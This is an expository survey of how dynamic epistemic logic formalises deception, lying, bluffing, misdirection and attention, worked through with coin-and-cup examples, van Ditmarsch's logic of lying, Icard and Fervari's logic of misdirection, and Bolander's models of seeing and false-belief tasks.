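# Deception and misdirection in dynamic epistemic logic, compared with belief-based definitions

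## Belief and action in dynamic epistemic logic

In the French Drop, a classic conjuring trick, a magician holds a coin in her left hand and appears to pass it to her right. The coin stays hidden in her left palm. She then opens her right hand, and the spectators, who believed the coin was there, find the hand empty.

A formal definition of this deception needs separate ways to state where the coin is and where the spectators believe it is, since the two differ. It must also represent the magician's action, the effect of that action on the spectators' beliefs, and the different action they think she is performing. *Beyond the Spell* (Icard and Fervari, 2024), which uses the trick as its main example, defines misdirection as an intentional action that causes some misrepresentation in an agent. Under that definition, the magician's intention must be represented too.

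Dynamic epistemic logic supplies everything on that list except the intention. It is the branch of modal logic that studies how actions change what agents know and believe. Its static part, epistemic logic, goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. The dynamic part began in 1989 with Plaza's logic of public announcements, in which every agent receives the same true sentence and everyone knows that everyone has received it, so no agent can deceive another. Gerbrandy and Groeneveld later allowed announcements that are false or reach only some of the agents, and in 1998 Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki found a general way to represent actions that look different to different agents. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, their approach has become so dominant that many authors use the name of the whole field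 for it.

### Worlds and beliefs

Epistemic logic represents an agent's beliefs by the possibilities they leave open. A possible world makes every basic proposition, such as "the coin lies heads up", either true or false. In a model M = (W, R, V), W is a set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world, R contains a relation R_a for each agent a, and V assigns to each basic proposition p the set of worlds where p is true. If w R_a v, then v is accessible for a from w, which means that a would consider v possible if w were actual. Diagrams show this as an arrow from w to v labelled a.

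Belief is truth in all accessible worlds:

- M, w ⊨ B_a φ if and only if M, v ⊨ φ for every v such that w R_a v.

The left side means that agent a believes φ at world w of model M. An agent who considers both a heads-world and a tails-world possible has no belief about which side of the coin is up, but one who considers only tails-worlds possible believes that tails is up, whether or not it is.

Because φ may contain a belief operator, one model covers beliefs about other people's beliefs to any depth. Two worlds can therefore have the same basic facts but differ in what people believe, if different arrows leave them.

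Under the definition, every agent believes all the logical consequences of her beliefs. Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss (2009), in *Epistemic Logic and Information Update*, accept that this is false of real people. They defend the idealization partly on the grounds that in games and war it is safest to assume that an opponent has worked out everything he could. A deceiver has the same reason to plan for a clever target.

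Logicians usually put three conditions on the arrows of a believer:

- Serial: from every world at least one world is accessible. The agent's beliefs are then consistent, so she never believes both φ and not-φ.
- Transitive: if w R_a v and v R_a u, then w R_a u. When the agent believes something, she believes that she believes it.
- Euclidean: if w R_a v and w R_a u, then v R_a u. When the agent does not believe something, she believes that she does not.

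The list leaves out reflexivity, the condition that every world is accessible from itself. If it were included, the agent would always consider the actual world possible, so everything she believed would be true. Reflexivity suits knowledge, but a logic of deception must omit it because a deceived agent may have ruled out the actual world.

### Actions as models

*The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* (Baltag, Moss and Solecki, 1999), a later version of their 1998 conference paper, represented actions with the same kind of structure as states of belief. Agents can be unsure which action is taking place, just as they can be unsure which world is actual, so actions too can have arrows between them. The intended applications included lying and secret communication from the start.

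An action model A = (E, →, pre, post) has four parts:

- E is a finite set of possible actions.
- →_a is a relation on E for each agent a. When e →_a f holds and e is the action taking place, a considers it possible that f is taking place.
- pre assigns to each action its precondition, the formula that must hold at a world for the action to happen there.
- post assigns to each action its postconditions, the new truth values that it gives to basic propositions.

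The 1999 version had no postconditions. For simplicity, Baltag and his co-authors considered only actions that change beliefs but not facts, though they described how to lift this restriction. *A Logic for Suspicious Players* (Baltag 2002) lifted it. In that paper, an action has a precondition, a factual content and an appearance to each agent. In Icard and Fervari's version, a postcondition makes a proposition true (⊤), makes it false (⊥) or leaves it unchanged.

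Product update combines a model of belief with an action model and gives the model that holds after the action. For M = (W, R, V) and A as above, the new model M ⊗ A has these parts:

- Worlds: all pairs (w, e) such that M, w ⊨ pre(e).
- Arrows: (w, e) R′_a (v, f) if and only if w R_a v and e →_a f.
- Facts: p is true at (w, e) if and only if M, w ⊨ post(e)(p).

The product pairs each world with each action that could happen there. At one pair, an agent considers another pair possible exactly when she considered its world possible from the first pair's world and its action possible from the first pair's action. The postconditions then determine which facts hold at each pair. If the world and action models are both transitive and Euclidean, so is the product. Icard and Fervari prove that seriality can fail, in which case an agent may have no accessible world left and so have inconsistent beliefs.

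### A coin under a cup

Suppose there are two agents, a and b, and a coin under a cup. Agent a, the deceiver, acts to mislead b, the target. (Icard and Fervari call them the "operator" and the "addressee".) Let h mean that the coin lies heads up. There are two worlds: w, where h is true, and v, where h is false. The coin lies heads up, so w is the actual world. Neither agent has looked, so in each world both agents consider both worlds possible. Each agent therefore has arrows from w to w, w to v, v to w and v to v.

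While b looks away, a lifts the cup, sees heads and puts the cup back. It does not occur to b that anything has happened. An action model for this, which can go by the name Peek, needs two actions:

- e: a sees that the coin lies heads up. The precondition is h.
- f: nothing happens. The precondition is ⊤, a formula true everywhere.

Neither action changes any facts. Agent a has arrows from e to e and from f to f, since she is right about which action is happening. Agent b has arrows from e to f and from f to f. Both sets of arrows are serial, transitive and Euclidean.

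Two worlds and two actions make four pairs, and the update keeps three of them: (w, e), (w, f) and (v, f). It removes (v, e) because agent a cannot see heads in v, where the coin lies tails up. The actual world is now (w, e).

At (w, e), agent a's only arrow goes to (w, e). Her arrows from w go to both worlds, but her only arrow from e goes to e, and (w, e) is the only surviving pair that contains e. Agent b's arrows from w also go to both worlds, but his only arrow from e goes to f, so he considers (w, f) and (v, f) possible. The same procedure gives the remaining rows.

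| World after the peek | Coin | Accessible to a | Accessible to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w, e), actual | heads | (w, e) | (w, f), (v, f) |
| (w, f) | heads | (w, f), (v, f) | (w, f), (v, f) |
| (v, f) | tails | (w, f), (v, f) | (w, f), (v, f) |

At the actual world, a believes that the coin lies heads up, so B_a h is true. Neither B_b h nor B_b ¬h is true, since b considers a heads-world and a tails-world possible, just as before. At (w, f) and at (v, f), a considers both sides of the coin possible, so ¬B_a h holds at every world accessible to b. Hence B_b ¬B_a h is true, and b has a false belief about a. The only world accessible to a is the actual one, so B_a B_b ¬B_a h is also true, and a is aware of b's mistake.

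Before the peek, b believed that a had not seen the coin, and this was true. The peek made it false, and b still believes it. If deceiving someone means giving him a false belief that he did not have before, this example does not obviously qualify, although b is plainly wrong about something a did without his knowledge.

### Being wrong about the action

Agent b is mistaken because, in Peek, his only arrow from e, the action that takes place, leads to f. He is therefore certain that a different action took place. In 1999, Baltag and his co-authors described agents in this position as "completely misinformed" about the action, as opposed to incompletely informed. Their example has the same structure: two children exchange information while a third is asleep, and the third does not consider it possible that they have.

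If b is instead merely suspicious, he has arrows from each of the two actions to both. From (w, e) he then considers all three surviving worlds possible, including (w, e) itself, where a believes h. So he goes from believing that a is ignorant to being unsure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a card player leaves his card face down on the table, goes out of the room, and when he returns considers it possible that his opponent has looked.

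In general, the rule for arrows makes (w, e) accessible from itself for b exactly when w was accessible from itself and e →_b e. An agent who considers the actual world possible has only true beliefs there. So a target who considered the actual world possible before the action can come to hold a false belief only if none of his arrows from the actual action leads back to it. To represent this change, an action model must allow actions that are not accessible from themselves. In *Logics for Epistemic Actions*, Baltag, Moss and Solecki (2022) contrast their method with a standard textbook that requires equivalence relations, under which every action is accessible from itself. They note that their more general arrows can also represent "cheating" in games.

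A mistake about the action can become a mistake about the coin. Suppose that both agents have seen heads, so that there is one world w, accessible to both, where h is true. While b looks away, a turns the coin over. Let t be this action, with the precondition h and a postcondition that makes h false, and let f again be the action in which nothing happens. Agent a has an arrow from t to t, b has one from t to f, and both have one from f to f. After the update the actual world is (w, t), where the coin lies tails up, and the only world accessible to b is (w, f), where it lies heads up. He believes h, and h is false. The French Drop fits the pattern with a small change: the magician keeps the coin, and the spectator's only arrow leads to an action in which she passes it. (Icard and Fervari's own model of the trick also covers what the spectators observe.)

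The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) gives an action model for a "misleading private announcement", in which one agent learns that something is true while the others think she has privately learned the opposite. In the coin example, a sees heads (action g, with precondition h), but b thinks that a has secretly seen tails (action k, with precondition ¬h), so b has an arrow from g to k. A secret look, as in Peek, is one that b takes for nothing, so b also has an arrow from k to f and one from f to itself.

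Applying this action model to the original two-world model gives the actual world (w, g), from which b considers only (v, k) possible. He therefore believes that the coin lies tails up and that a believes it too. Both beliefs are false, as intended. But from (v, k) his arrows lead to (w, f), where the coin lies heads up, and to (v, f), where it lies tails up. So b believes that the coin lies tails up and also believes that he does not believe it. This happens because his arrows in the action model are not transitive: they go from g to k and from k to f, but not from g to f. Icard and Fervari rule out this action model because they impose the three conditions on action models as well as on models of belief. Replacing b's arrow from k to f with one from k to itself repairs the model, but b then takes a to be aware that he has noticed her looking.

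### What would hold after an action

The language of dynamic epistemic logic has formulas about the results of actions. For an action model A and an action e in it:

- [A,e]φ is true at w if and only if, *if* pre(e) holds at w, then φ holds at (w, e) in the updated model.
- ⟨A,e⟩φ is true at w if and only if pre(e) holds at w *and* φ holds at (w, e) in the updated model.

The first, the box, is a conditional, and the second, the diamond, is a conjunction. In the coin example, [Peek,e]B_a h and ⟨Peek,e⟩B_a h are both true at w. At v, the coin lies tails up, so a cannot see heads and the event cannot occur. The diamond is therefore false at v, while the box is vacuously true, as is [Peek,e]φ for every φ, including contradictions. A definition of successful deception that used only the box would count a deceiver as successful wherever she could not act. Icard and Fervari recommend the diamond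 for cases where the action has to be possible.

A diamond formula describes what would hold after an action that is possible at a world, whether or not that action takes place. At w, ⟨Peek,e⟩B_a h and ⟨Peek,f⟩¬B_a h are both true, although only one of the two actions can happen next. If a peeks, she will believe heads, and if nothing happens, she will not.

The box also gives a compact rule for finding out what an agent will believe:

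- [A,e]B_b φ is equivalent to pre(e) → ⋀{B_b [A,f]φ : e →_b f}.

⋀ stands for the conjunction of all the formulas in the set. So, provided that e can happen, b will believe φ after e if and only if he already believes, of every action his arrows reach from e, that φ would hold after it. The actual action affects what he will believe only through its precondition and the arrows that leave it. In Peek, b's arrows reach only the action in which nothing happens, so after the peek he believes exactly what he believed before. Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss give this as a general law for fully private announcements: as long as the announcement is true, an outsider believes something afterwards if and only if she believed it already.

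After the update, no formula of the language can express that a peeked or that b suspects her of it. Baltag, Moss and Solecki acknowledged this in 1999 and built a second language, whose sentences describe actions instead of worlds, to express such things. The main language can describe only an action's effects, and different actions can have the same effects. Baltag and colleagues arrive at the same final state whether two people open a box and see heads or hear someone shout "heads" from outside, and they conclude that their representations cannot distinguish sources of information.

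Action models also leave out the agent who performs an action, as the same authors remark, and the 1999 version set intentions aside from the outset. In the story told about Peek, a lifts the cup, but the model contains only two preconditions and four arrows. It would be the same if a passer-by had whispered "heads" to a while b happened to be looking the other way, and a had never meant to hide anything from b.

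## Lying as an action with belief preconditions

Although an action model does not name the agent who performs an action, its preconditions can refer to what that agent believes. This is enough to distinguish a lie from an honest statement in the same words. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, Hans van Ditmarsch starts from the traditional definition, on which you lie to me that p if you say p while believing that p is false and intending that I believe p. He keeps the belief condition but drops the intention condition, and classifies announcements of p by what the speaker, agent a, believes when she makes them.

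| Announcement that p | Precondition |
|---|---|
| truthful | B_a p |
| lying | B_a ¬p |
| bluffing | ¬(B_a p ∨ B_a ¬p) |

If a's beliefs are consistent, exactly one of the three preconditions holds. "Truthful" here means honest, so a speaker who says p because she mistakenly believes it makes a truthful announcement, even though p is false. Saying p while believing it false is a lie even if p is true. Van Ditmarsch considers a wider precondition for bluffing, ¬B_a p, which would make every lie a bluff. He rejects it because people commonly think it worse to say what you believe to be false than to say what you merely do not believe.

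Whether an announcement is a lie or a bluff can depend on its wording. If a has no opinion about p, she bluffs by saying "p" but lies by saying "I believe that p", because by introspection she believes that she does not believe p. Van Ditmarsch prefers to count both as bluffing, and he shows how to remove the redundant "I believe that" from any announcement before classifying it.

He defends the omission of intention by comparing his logic with the theory of belief revision, which models how a person absorbs new information without modelling how that information came to be acceptable. He also puts no condition on the listener. One could require that b consider p possible, or that a believe that b does, but a speaker may not know whether such conditions hold, and what she says can still be a lie. Leaving out intention means that reciting a story can count as lying. His paper's title comes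 from a Grimm fairy tale in which roasted fowls fly and a millstone swims across the Rhine. Someone reciting the tale believes nearly every sentence of it to be false, so by the precondition alone she is lying, though she expects nobody to believe her. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2015) instead uses a language that can express intention as well as belief.

### Cutting arrows

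Suppose that a now lifts the cup from the earlier coin example in plain view. Agent b sees her look but cannot see the coin. Let p mean that the coin lies tails up. The coin lies heads up at the actual world w and tails up at v. Agent a has one arrow from w to w and one from v to v, while b has arrows from each world to both. If a then says "tails", she is lying, because B_a ¬p holds at w.

In van Ditmarsch's logic, an announcement of φ by a leaves the worlds and the facts as they were and changes the arrows as follows:

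- R′_a = R_a
- R′_b = R_b ∩ (W × {v : M, v ⊨ B_a φ})

The announcement leaves the speaker's arrows unchanged and removes all of the listener b's arrows except those that lead to worlds where the speaker believes what she is saying. The rule is the same for truthful, lying and bluffing announcements, because b cannot tell them apart.

In the example, B_a p holds at v and not at w, so b loses his two arrows to w.

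| World | Coin | Accessible to a, before and after | Accessible to b before | Accessible to b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w, actual | heads | w | w, v | v |
| v | tails | v | w, v | v |

At w, b now believes p. He also believes that a believes p, because she believes p at v. Agent a still believes ¬p. The only world accessible to her is w, where b believes p, so she believes that her lie has worked.

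Plaza's logic of public announcements instead deletes every world where the announced sentence is false, which here would include w, the actual world. Van Ditmarsch gives a general reason why deleting worlds cannot represent lying. If everyone's beliefs are correct in the initial model, so that every world is accessible from itself, then the worlds that remain after a deletion are still accessible from themselves, and nobody can acquire a false belief. A successful lie must therefore remove b's arrow from w to w but keep w itself. Gerbrandy and Groeneveld's version of public announcements already cut arrows in this way. When the announced sentence is true, cutting arrows and deleting worlds make the same formulas true at the actual world.

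Product update does delete pairs of worlds and actions, but it can still represent the lie. Van Ditmarsch's action model has three actions, *truth*, *lie* and *bluff*, with the preconditions in the first table. Agent a has an arrow from each action to itself, and b has one from each action to *truth*. In the coin example the surviving pairs are (w, *lie*) and (v, *truth*), and b's only arrow from (w, *lie*) leads to (v, *truth*). The actual world survives because it pairs with the lie. The general rule for belief after an action then gives:

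- [*lie*]B_b ψ is equivalent to B_a ¬φ → B_b [*truth*]ψ.

If agent a is in a position to lie to agent b that φ, then after the lie b will believe whatever b already believed would hold after an honest announcement of φ.

### Lies and false public announcements

Logicians often represent "a truthfully says p" as a true public announcement, by an outside observer, that a believes p (B_a p). The analogous translation of "a lies that p" as a false public announcement of B_a p fails. Van Ditmarsch considers this failure the main reason for a separate logic of lying.

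A public announcement cuts the arrows of every agent, including the speaker, a. In the coin example, B_a p is true only at v, so a would lose her only arrow from w, which leads back to w. She would then believe her own lie, and since she had already seen heads, her beliefs would be inconsistent. A lie told by an agent inside the model must therefore affect the listener and the speaker differently.

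### The verbal actions of DLM

The Dynamic Logic of Misdirection (DLM), which Icard and Fervari introduce in *Beyond the Spell*, has two verbal actions of this kind. (It also has two visual ones, show+ and show−, with preconditions about what agents observe.) The truthful action, tell+_a(φ), is an action model with the following parts:

- Actions: e, which takes place, and f.
- Arrows for a: from each action to both.
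- Arrows for b, and for every other agent except a: from e to f and from f to f.
- Preconditions: pre(e) = B_a φ and pre(f) = φ ∧ B_a φ.
- Postconditions: every proposition keeps its truth value.

The untruthful action, tell−_a(φ), is the same except that pre(e) = B_a ¬φ. DLM has no separate action for bluffing.

Applying tell−_a(p) to the coin example gives the same result as before. Only w satisfies B_a ¬p and only v satisfies p ∧ B_a p, so the surviving pairs are (w, e) and (v, f). At (w, e), b considers only (v, f) possible, so he believes that the coin is tails up.

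Agent a's arrows run from the lie to f, in which she would be honest, but they have no effect. A liar believes that φ is false, so φ is false at every world she considers possible, and f cannot happen at any of them.

The precondition of f affects which worlds the listener keeps. Van Ditmarsch's listener keeps every world where a believes φ, while DLM's keeps only those where φ is also true. Suppose b also considers a third world, u, possible. In u the coin is heads up, but a has misread it and believes it is tails up (her only arrow from u leads to v). After a lies that the coin is tails up, van Ditmarsch's b still has arrows to v and u, so he believes that a believes tails but has no belief about which side is up. After DLM's tell−, b's only arrow leads to (v, f), so he believes the coin is tails up.

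For van Ditmarsch, a successful lie results in B_b p, but his update guarantees only B_b B_a p unless b already trusts a to be right. DLM builds that trust into the action, so b believes a's honest mistakes as readily as a's lies. If u is the actual world and a sincerely says "tails", tell+ gives b a false belief about the coin, whereas van Ditmarsch's update gives him only the true belief that a thinks it is tails.

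### A listener who cannot believe the speaker

Suppose b has also seen the coin, so his only arrow from w leads back to w. When a says "tails", the announcement removes this arrow, because a does not believe tails at w. No world is then accessible to b, and since belief is truth in all accessible worlds, he believes every formula, including p and ¬p. The same happens in DLM. Icard and Fervari call this undesirable but note that it is a standard feature of dynamic epistemic logic, and they do not remedy it.

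A listener with no opinion about the coin can end up in the same state. After the secret look in Peek, a has no belief about the coin at either of the two worlds that b considers possible. If she now says "tails", b keeps only his arrows to worlds where she believes tails. There are none, so he loses both arrows and believes everything. An honest "heads" would have the same effect. In these logics, b can believe what a says only if he considers it possible that she has an opinion. Van Ditmarsch suggests a precondition for successful lying that rules this out: the speaker believes ¬φ, the listener considers φ possible, and they commonly believe that she has an opinion on φ and he has none.

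### Credulous, sceptical and revising listeners

Van Ditmarsch distinguishes three ways a listener can respond to an announcement that contradicts his beliefs. The listener can accept it and end up with inconsistent beliefs, reject it, or accept it and give up some of his earlier beliefs.

One example shows all three. A coin is under one of three cups: cup 1 in world c1, cup 2 in c2 and cup 3 in c3. Agent a has looked under all the cups, and b knows this. The coin is under cup 1, and b believes so. If he had to give up that belief, he would believe it was under cup 2, and if he had to give that up too, under cup 3. Then a says, "It is not under cup 1."

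A credulous listener follows the rule already given. All of b's arrows lead to c1, where a does not believe what she is saying, so b loses them all. With no arrows left, he believes everything.

For a sceptical listener, van Ditmarsch splits each of the three actions in two, according to whether b considers the announced sentence possible. If he does, he takes the speaker to be truthful, as before. Otherwise, his arrows lead to *truth*, *lie* and *bluff* alike, so the announcement gives him no reason to change his mind about the facts. In the example, b still believes that the coin is under cup 1. He considers only c1 possible, and since a has seen the coin there, he concludes that she lied. In general, the speaker cannot tell from the announcement itself whether the listener has accepted it.

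This does not always keep beliefs consistent, because the test checks only whether b considers the announced sentence possible. After the secret look in Peek, b considers it possible that the coin lies tails up. In the sceptical model, he therefore takes a's "tails" as truthful. But she has no belief about the coin at either of the worlds he considers possible, so he again loses all his arrows. Testing whether b considers it possible that a *believes* the sentence would avoid the problem.

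Representing the revising listener requires a richer model. In a plausibility model, each agent has a set of worlds that she cannot rule out, ordered from more to less plausible. She believes what is true in the most plausible of these worlds and knows what is true in all of them. In the example, b cannot rule out any of the three worlds, and he orders them c1, c2, c3.

The action model has an ordering as well. Agent b cannot rule out *truth*, *bluff* or *lie*, and he finds them plausible in that order. Van Ditmarsch uses an update rule from Baltag and Sonja Smets, which gives the action priority over the world:

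- (s, e) is more plausible than (t, f) if e is more plausible than f, or if e and f are equally plausible and s is more plausible than t.

The update on the three cups then goes as follows.

1. At c1, a believes that the coin is under cup 1, so her announcement can only be a lie. At c2 and c3 it can only be truthful. Bluffing is possible nowhere, since she has looked.
2. The surviving pairs are (c1, *lie*), (c2, *truth*) and (c3, *truth*).
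3. Both pairs with *truth* come before the pair with *lie*. Between those two, b's old ordering decides.
4. The new ordering is (c2, *truth*), (c3, *truth*), (c1, *lie*).

So b now believes that the coin is under cup 2. His beliefs are consistent, but he has replaced a true belief with a false one. Agent a never mentioned cup 2, and b's belief about it comes from his own earlier plausibility ordering. The actual world is still in the model, as the least plausible of the three. If b later sees that cups 2 and 3 are empty, he will believe that the coin is under cup 1 and that a lied to him.

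| Listener | Belief about the coin after the lie |
|---|---|
| Credulous | every formula, so all three cups and none |
| Sceptical | cup 1 |
| Revising | cup 2 |

The plausibility treatment also handles the secret look. Suppose b has not ruled out the actual world, where a has looked, but finds it less plausible than the two worlds where she has not. When a says "tails", her announcement is a lie at the actual world and a bluff at the other two. Since b finds bluffing more plausible than lying, he concludes that she is bluffing and remains undecided about the coin.

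*The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch, 2026) changes the logic underlying action models to one with three truth values, 1, ½ and 0, in which a formula holds if its value is 1 or ½. A formula with the value ½ holds together with its negation, but other formulas do not follow from the contradiction, so an agent can have conflicting beliefs about p without believing everything. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch intend the contradictions to be temporary and use postconditions to represent recovery from lies and mistakes.

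### Lies that become true

An announcement without postconditions cannot turn the coin over, so a false statement about the coin remains false after someone makes it. A statement about beliefs may not. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018), in *True Lies*, define a true lie as a formula that becomes true when announced, whenever it was false before:

- ¬φ → [φ]φ is valid.

In a model that leaves out the speaker, a lie is just a false public announcement that φ. It removes every agent's arrows to worlds where φ is false.

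Their main example is p ∨ B_b p. In the coin story, it reads "The coin lies tails up, or you believe that it does." Suppose the coin lies heads up and b has no opinion, with arrows to both w and v. Both halves of the sentence are false at w, but the first half is true at v. The announcement leaves b with arrows to v only, so he believes the coin lies tails up. The second half is then true at w, which makes the whole sentence true there.

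Agent b has still been misled. He believes the announced sentence, which is now true, but he also believes p, which is false. A definition of deception based only on whether the announced sentence was false afterwards would not count this case as deception.

Some formulas meet the definition in a less interesting way. If b has no opinion and hears "You believe that the coin lies tails up", the sentence is false at both worlds, so he loses all his arrows. He then believes everything, including p, and the sentence becomes true. To exclude such cases, Ågotnes and colleagues single out *believable* true lies, which the listener considers possible before the announcement.

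A lie can also become true later in a conversation. Van Ditmarsch's example is a riddle in which Anne and Bill each hear a natural number in private and know that the two numbers are consecutive. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3.

1. Anne says truthfully that she does not know Bill's number. This rules out her having 0, since she would then know that he had 1.
2. Bill says, "I know your number." This is a lie, because he considers both 2 and 4 possible.
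3. Anne believes him. If he had 3 he could not know her number, but if he had 1 he could, because she has just ruled out 0. She concludes that he has 1 and says, "I know your number." She is honest but mistaken.
4. Bill realises that Anne has 2. With 4, she would have known that he was lying. He now knows her number, as he had falsely said he did.

In other cases the facts themselves change. Ågotnes and colleagues describe two friends who are hesitating to go to a party. Each hears, falsely, that the other is going, so both change their minds and go. The model combines private announcements with private changes of fact, which postconditions can represent. By van Ditmarsch's preconditions, someone who told the friends this while believing it false would have lied to both of them, whether or not they then went.

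*Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements* (2026) and *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026) continue this work by studying what happens when someone announces the same formula repeatedly. Both cover true lies and "impossible lies", which remain false after an announcement whenever they were false before. Every plain lie about the coin is an impossible lie. Ågotnes and colleagues had already shown that repeating an announcement can make the formula switch between true and false in any pattern.

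### Deception by lying, bluffing and telling the truth

Under van Ditmarsch's definition, a speaker can lie without fooling anyone. In 2015 Chiaki Sakama used the same logic of announcements to define deception, which he divided into deception by lying, by bluffing and by telling the truth. Fowler, Thieme and Licato write in *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes* (2017) that, for Sakama, an act counts as deception only if it succeeds. They find his definition closest to one that the philosopher James Mahon discusses, in which x deceives y if x causes y to believe something false that x does not believe to be true.

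One way to write that condition with van Ditmarsch's announcements uses two formulas, φ for what a says and ψ for what b comes to believe. For a ψ about facts, a's announcement of φ deceives b when the following is true:

- ¬ψ ∧ ¬B_a ψ ∧ ¬B_b ψ ∧ ⟨a announces φ⟩B_b ψ

The announcement can be a *truth*, a *lie* or a *bluff*. The clause ¬B_b ψ is a rough substitute for "causes", since it requires only that b did not believe ψ beforehand.

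When a says "tails" after seeing heads, φ and ψ are both p, and she deceives b by lying. If she has no opinion and says "tails" when the coin lies heads up, she deceives b by bluffing, provided he trusts her.

Deception by telling the truth needs a different φ and ψ. Suppose a knows that the coin is under cup 1, but b has ruled this out and considers only cups 2 and 3 possible. He knows that a has looked. She says, "It is not under cup 3", which is true and she believes it. He loses his arrow to c3, so he comes to believe that the coin is under cup 2. This is false, and a does not believe it.

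The example works only because b was already mistaken. If an announcement is truthful, a believes φ at the actual world, and van Ditmarsch's rule preserves any arrow that b has from that world to itself. A listener who considered the actual world possible still does, so he has no false beliefs afterwards. In this logic, honest speech can therefore mislead only someone who has already ruled out the actual world. In ordinary life, a true statement can also mislead through what the listener infers from the speaker's choice to say it, but the update does not model these inferences.

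The result is different for lies and bluffs if ψ may also concern beliefs. Suppose that a misreads the coin as heads and says "tails" to fool b, but the coin is in fact tails up. If b believes her, he is right about the coin but wrongly believes that a thinks it is tails up. With ψ = B_a φ, a lie or bluff about a fact is a deception whenever it leads a listener with consistent beliefs to take the speaker as honest, unless he already falsely believed that she believed φ. If ψ must concern the facts, the lie about the misread coin is not a deception.

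Sakama's definitions deal mainly with credulous listeners. Fowler and colleagues object that deceiving such listeners is hardly worth studying, because they believe whatever a speaker tells them. Fowler and colleagues prefer listeners who accept only what is consistent with their existing beliefs, so a deceiver has to choose lies that fit those beliefs.

The condition above requires b to end with a false belief, so a has not deceived him if she only prevents him from finding out where the coin is. It also requires an announcement, so it does not cover a speaker who misleads by staying silent. Sakama's 2021 paper *Deception in Epistemic Causal Logic* adds deception by omission as a fourth type. It also replaces the comparison of beliefs before and after the announcement with an explicit causal relation between what the speaker says and what the hearer believes.

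## Observing without believing

Apart from one secretly turned coin, the deceptions so far have depended on something the deceiver says. In the French Drop, the magician needs no words, because her hand movements mislead the spectators who watch them. To describe this, a logic must be able to express what an agent sees separately from what he believes.

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished seeing a thing from seeing that something is so. Suppose a man lost in thought looks out of a window as a parrot flies past. The bird is in plain view, so he sees it, even if he forms no belief about it. Dretske called this simple seeing. A woman beside him recognises the bird and sees *that* a parrot is flying past, which is epistemic seeing.

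A person can see a parrot without having any belief about it, as long as the parrot is there. Seeing that a parrot is flying past requires both that one is flying past and that the viewer believes it. Someone who mistakes a toy glider for a parrot only thinks she sees that a parrot is flying past.

Icard and Fervari base their logic on this distinction, using the terms "atomic" and "epistemic" observation. They add the case of belief without observation, as when someone believes a car has crashed because a witness told her. Earlier logicians had instead approached perception by asking who is in a position to learn from an action.

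### Who sees the action

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether a child can attribute to someone else a belief that the child knows to be false. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the child has to say where Sally believes the marble is. The right answer is the basket, but children under four usually say the box.

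In *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander (2014) first models Anne's move in the same way as the secretly turned coin. There are two actions, *move* and *nothing*, and Sally's only arrow from *move* leads to *nothing*. She therefore still believes that the marble is in the basket, which is the right result if she has left the room. But if she never leaves, the same action model still gives her a false belief, even though she watches the move. The arrows fix in advance who sees the action, but this should depend on the situation in which it happens.

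Bolander's solution adds basic propositions of the form "i sees j", which mean that agent i observes whatever agent j does. It also attaches conditions to the arrows of the action model. Sally has an arrow from *move* to itself at worlds where she sees Anne, and an arrow from *move* to *nothing* at worlds where she does not. Anne always has an arrow from *move* to itself, because she is acting.

One action model now covers both stories. If Sally is out of the room, the result is the same as before. If she is in the room, she considers only the actual world possible after the move and believes the marble is in the box.

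Because "i sees j" is a basic proposition, agents can be wrong about it. In a harder task, John puts chocolate in a drawer, leaves, and then watches through the window as Mary moves it to a box. Mary believes that he does not see her. After the update, John believes the chocolate is in the box, while Mary believes that he believes it is in the drawer. Bolander needs only two actions to model any such move, whereas a standard action model for n agents would need 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1. *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) describes a humanoid robot that uses this kind of reasoning to take other agents' perspectives.

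The main assumption of Bolander's "Seeing Is Believing" is that an agent who sees another comes to believe whatever the other brings about. This gives the wrong result for the French Drop. The spectators may watch the magician from beginning to end, so by Bolander's rule they would believe that she had kept the coin. His framework can represent a deceiver who waits until the target has left the room, but not one who deceives the target while he watches. Bolander also excludes untruthful announcements, which some false-belief tasks involve.

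### Attention

A spectator can watch a scene and still miss part of it. Logics of attention represent this with basic propositions about what each agent is attending to.

The first of these logics had one such proposition per agent. van Ditmarsch, Herzig and colleagues (2013), in *Listen to Me! Public Announcements to Agents That Pay Attention—or Not*, wrote h_b for "b is paying attention", in the sense of hearing everything that anyone announces. Bolander, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2016), in *Announcements to Attentive Agents*, presented the logic again with common belief added to the language. What b believes after an announcement of φ depends on h_b:

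- [φ]B_b ψ is equivalent to (h_b → B_b(φ → [φ]ψ)) ∧ (¬h_b → B_b ψ).

An attentive agent accepts the announced formula φ, which may be false, while an inattentive agent keeps the beliefs he had. For example, an outsider might announce "tails" when the coin lies heads up and b has no opinion about it. Agent b then acquires a false belief about the coin only if he is listening. If he is not, he still has no opinion about the coin, but he wrongly believes that nobody has heard anything.

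In one version of this logic, agents are never wrong about their own attention. Its axioms include h_b → B_b h_b and ¬h_b → B_b ¬h_b. The second one, together with consistent beliefs, implies that b cannot believe he is attending when he is not. (If he were not attending, he would believe that too, and would have contradictory beliefs.)

Psychological evidence counts against that axiom. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people watch a film of a basketball game and count the passes made by the players in white. Partway through, someone in a gorilla suit walks through the group. About half of the viewers do not notice the gorilla, and many are surprised when they find out. In *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents*, Belardinelli and Bolander (2023) take this surprise as a sign that people have false beliefs about how much they are attending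 to, and they drop both axioms.

They also make attention selective. Their atom h_b p means that b is paying attention to *whether* p. When a scene reveals several facts at once, two rules determine b's arrows from the action that takes place:

- Attentiveness: if b attends to whether p, then in every action he considers possible, the scene reveals the truth about p and he is attending to it.
- Inertia: if b does not attend to whether p, then in every action he considers possible, the scene reveals nothing about p.

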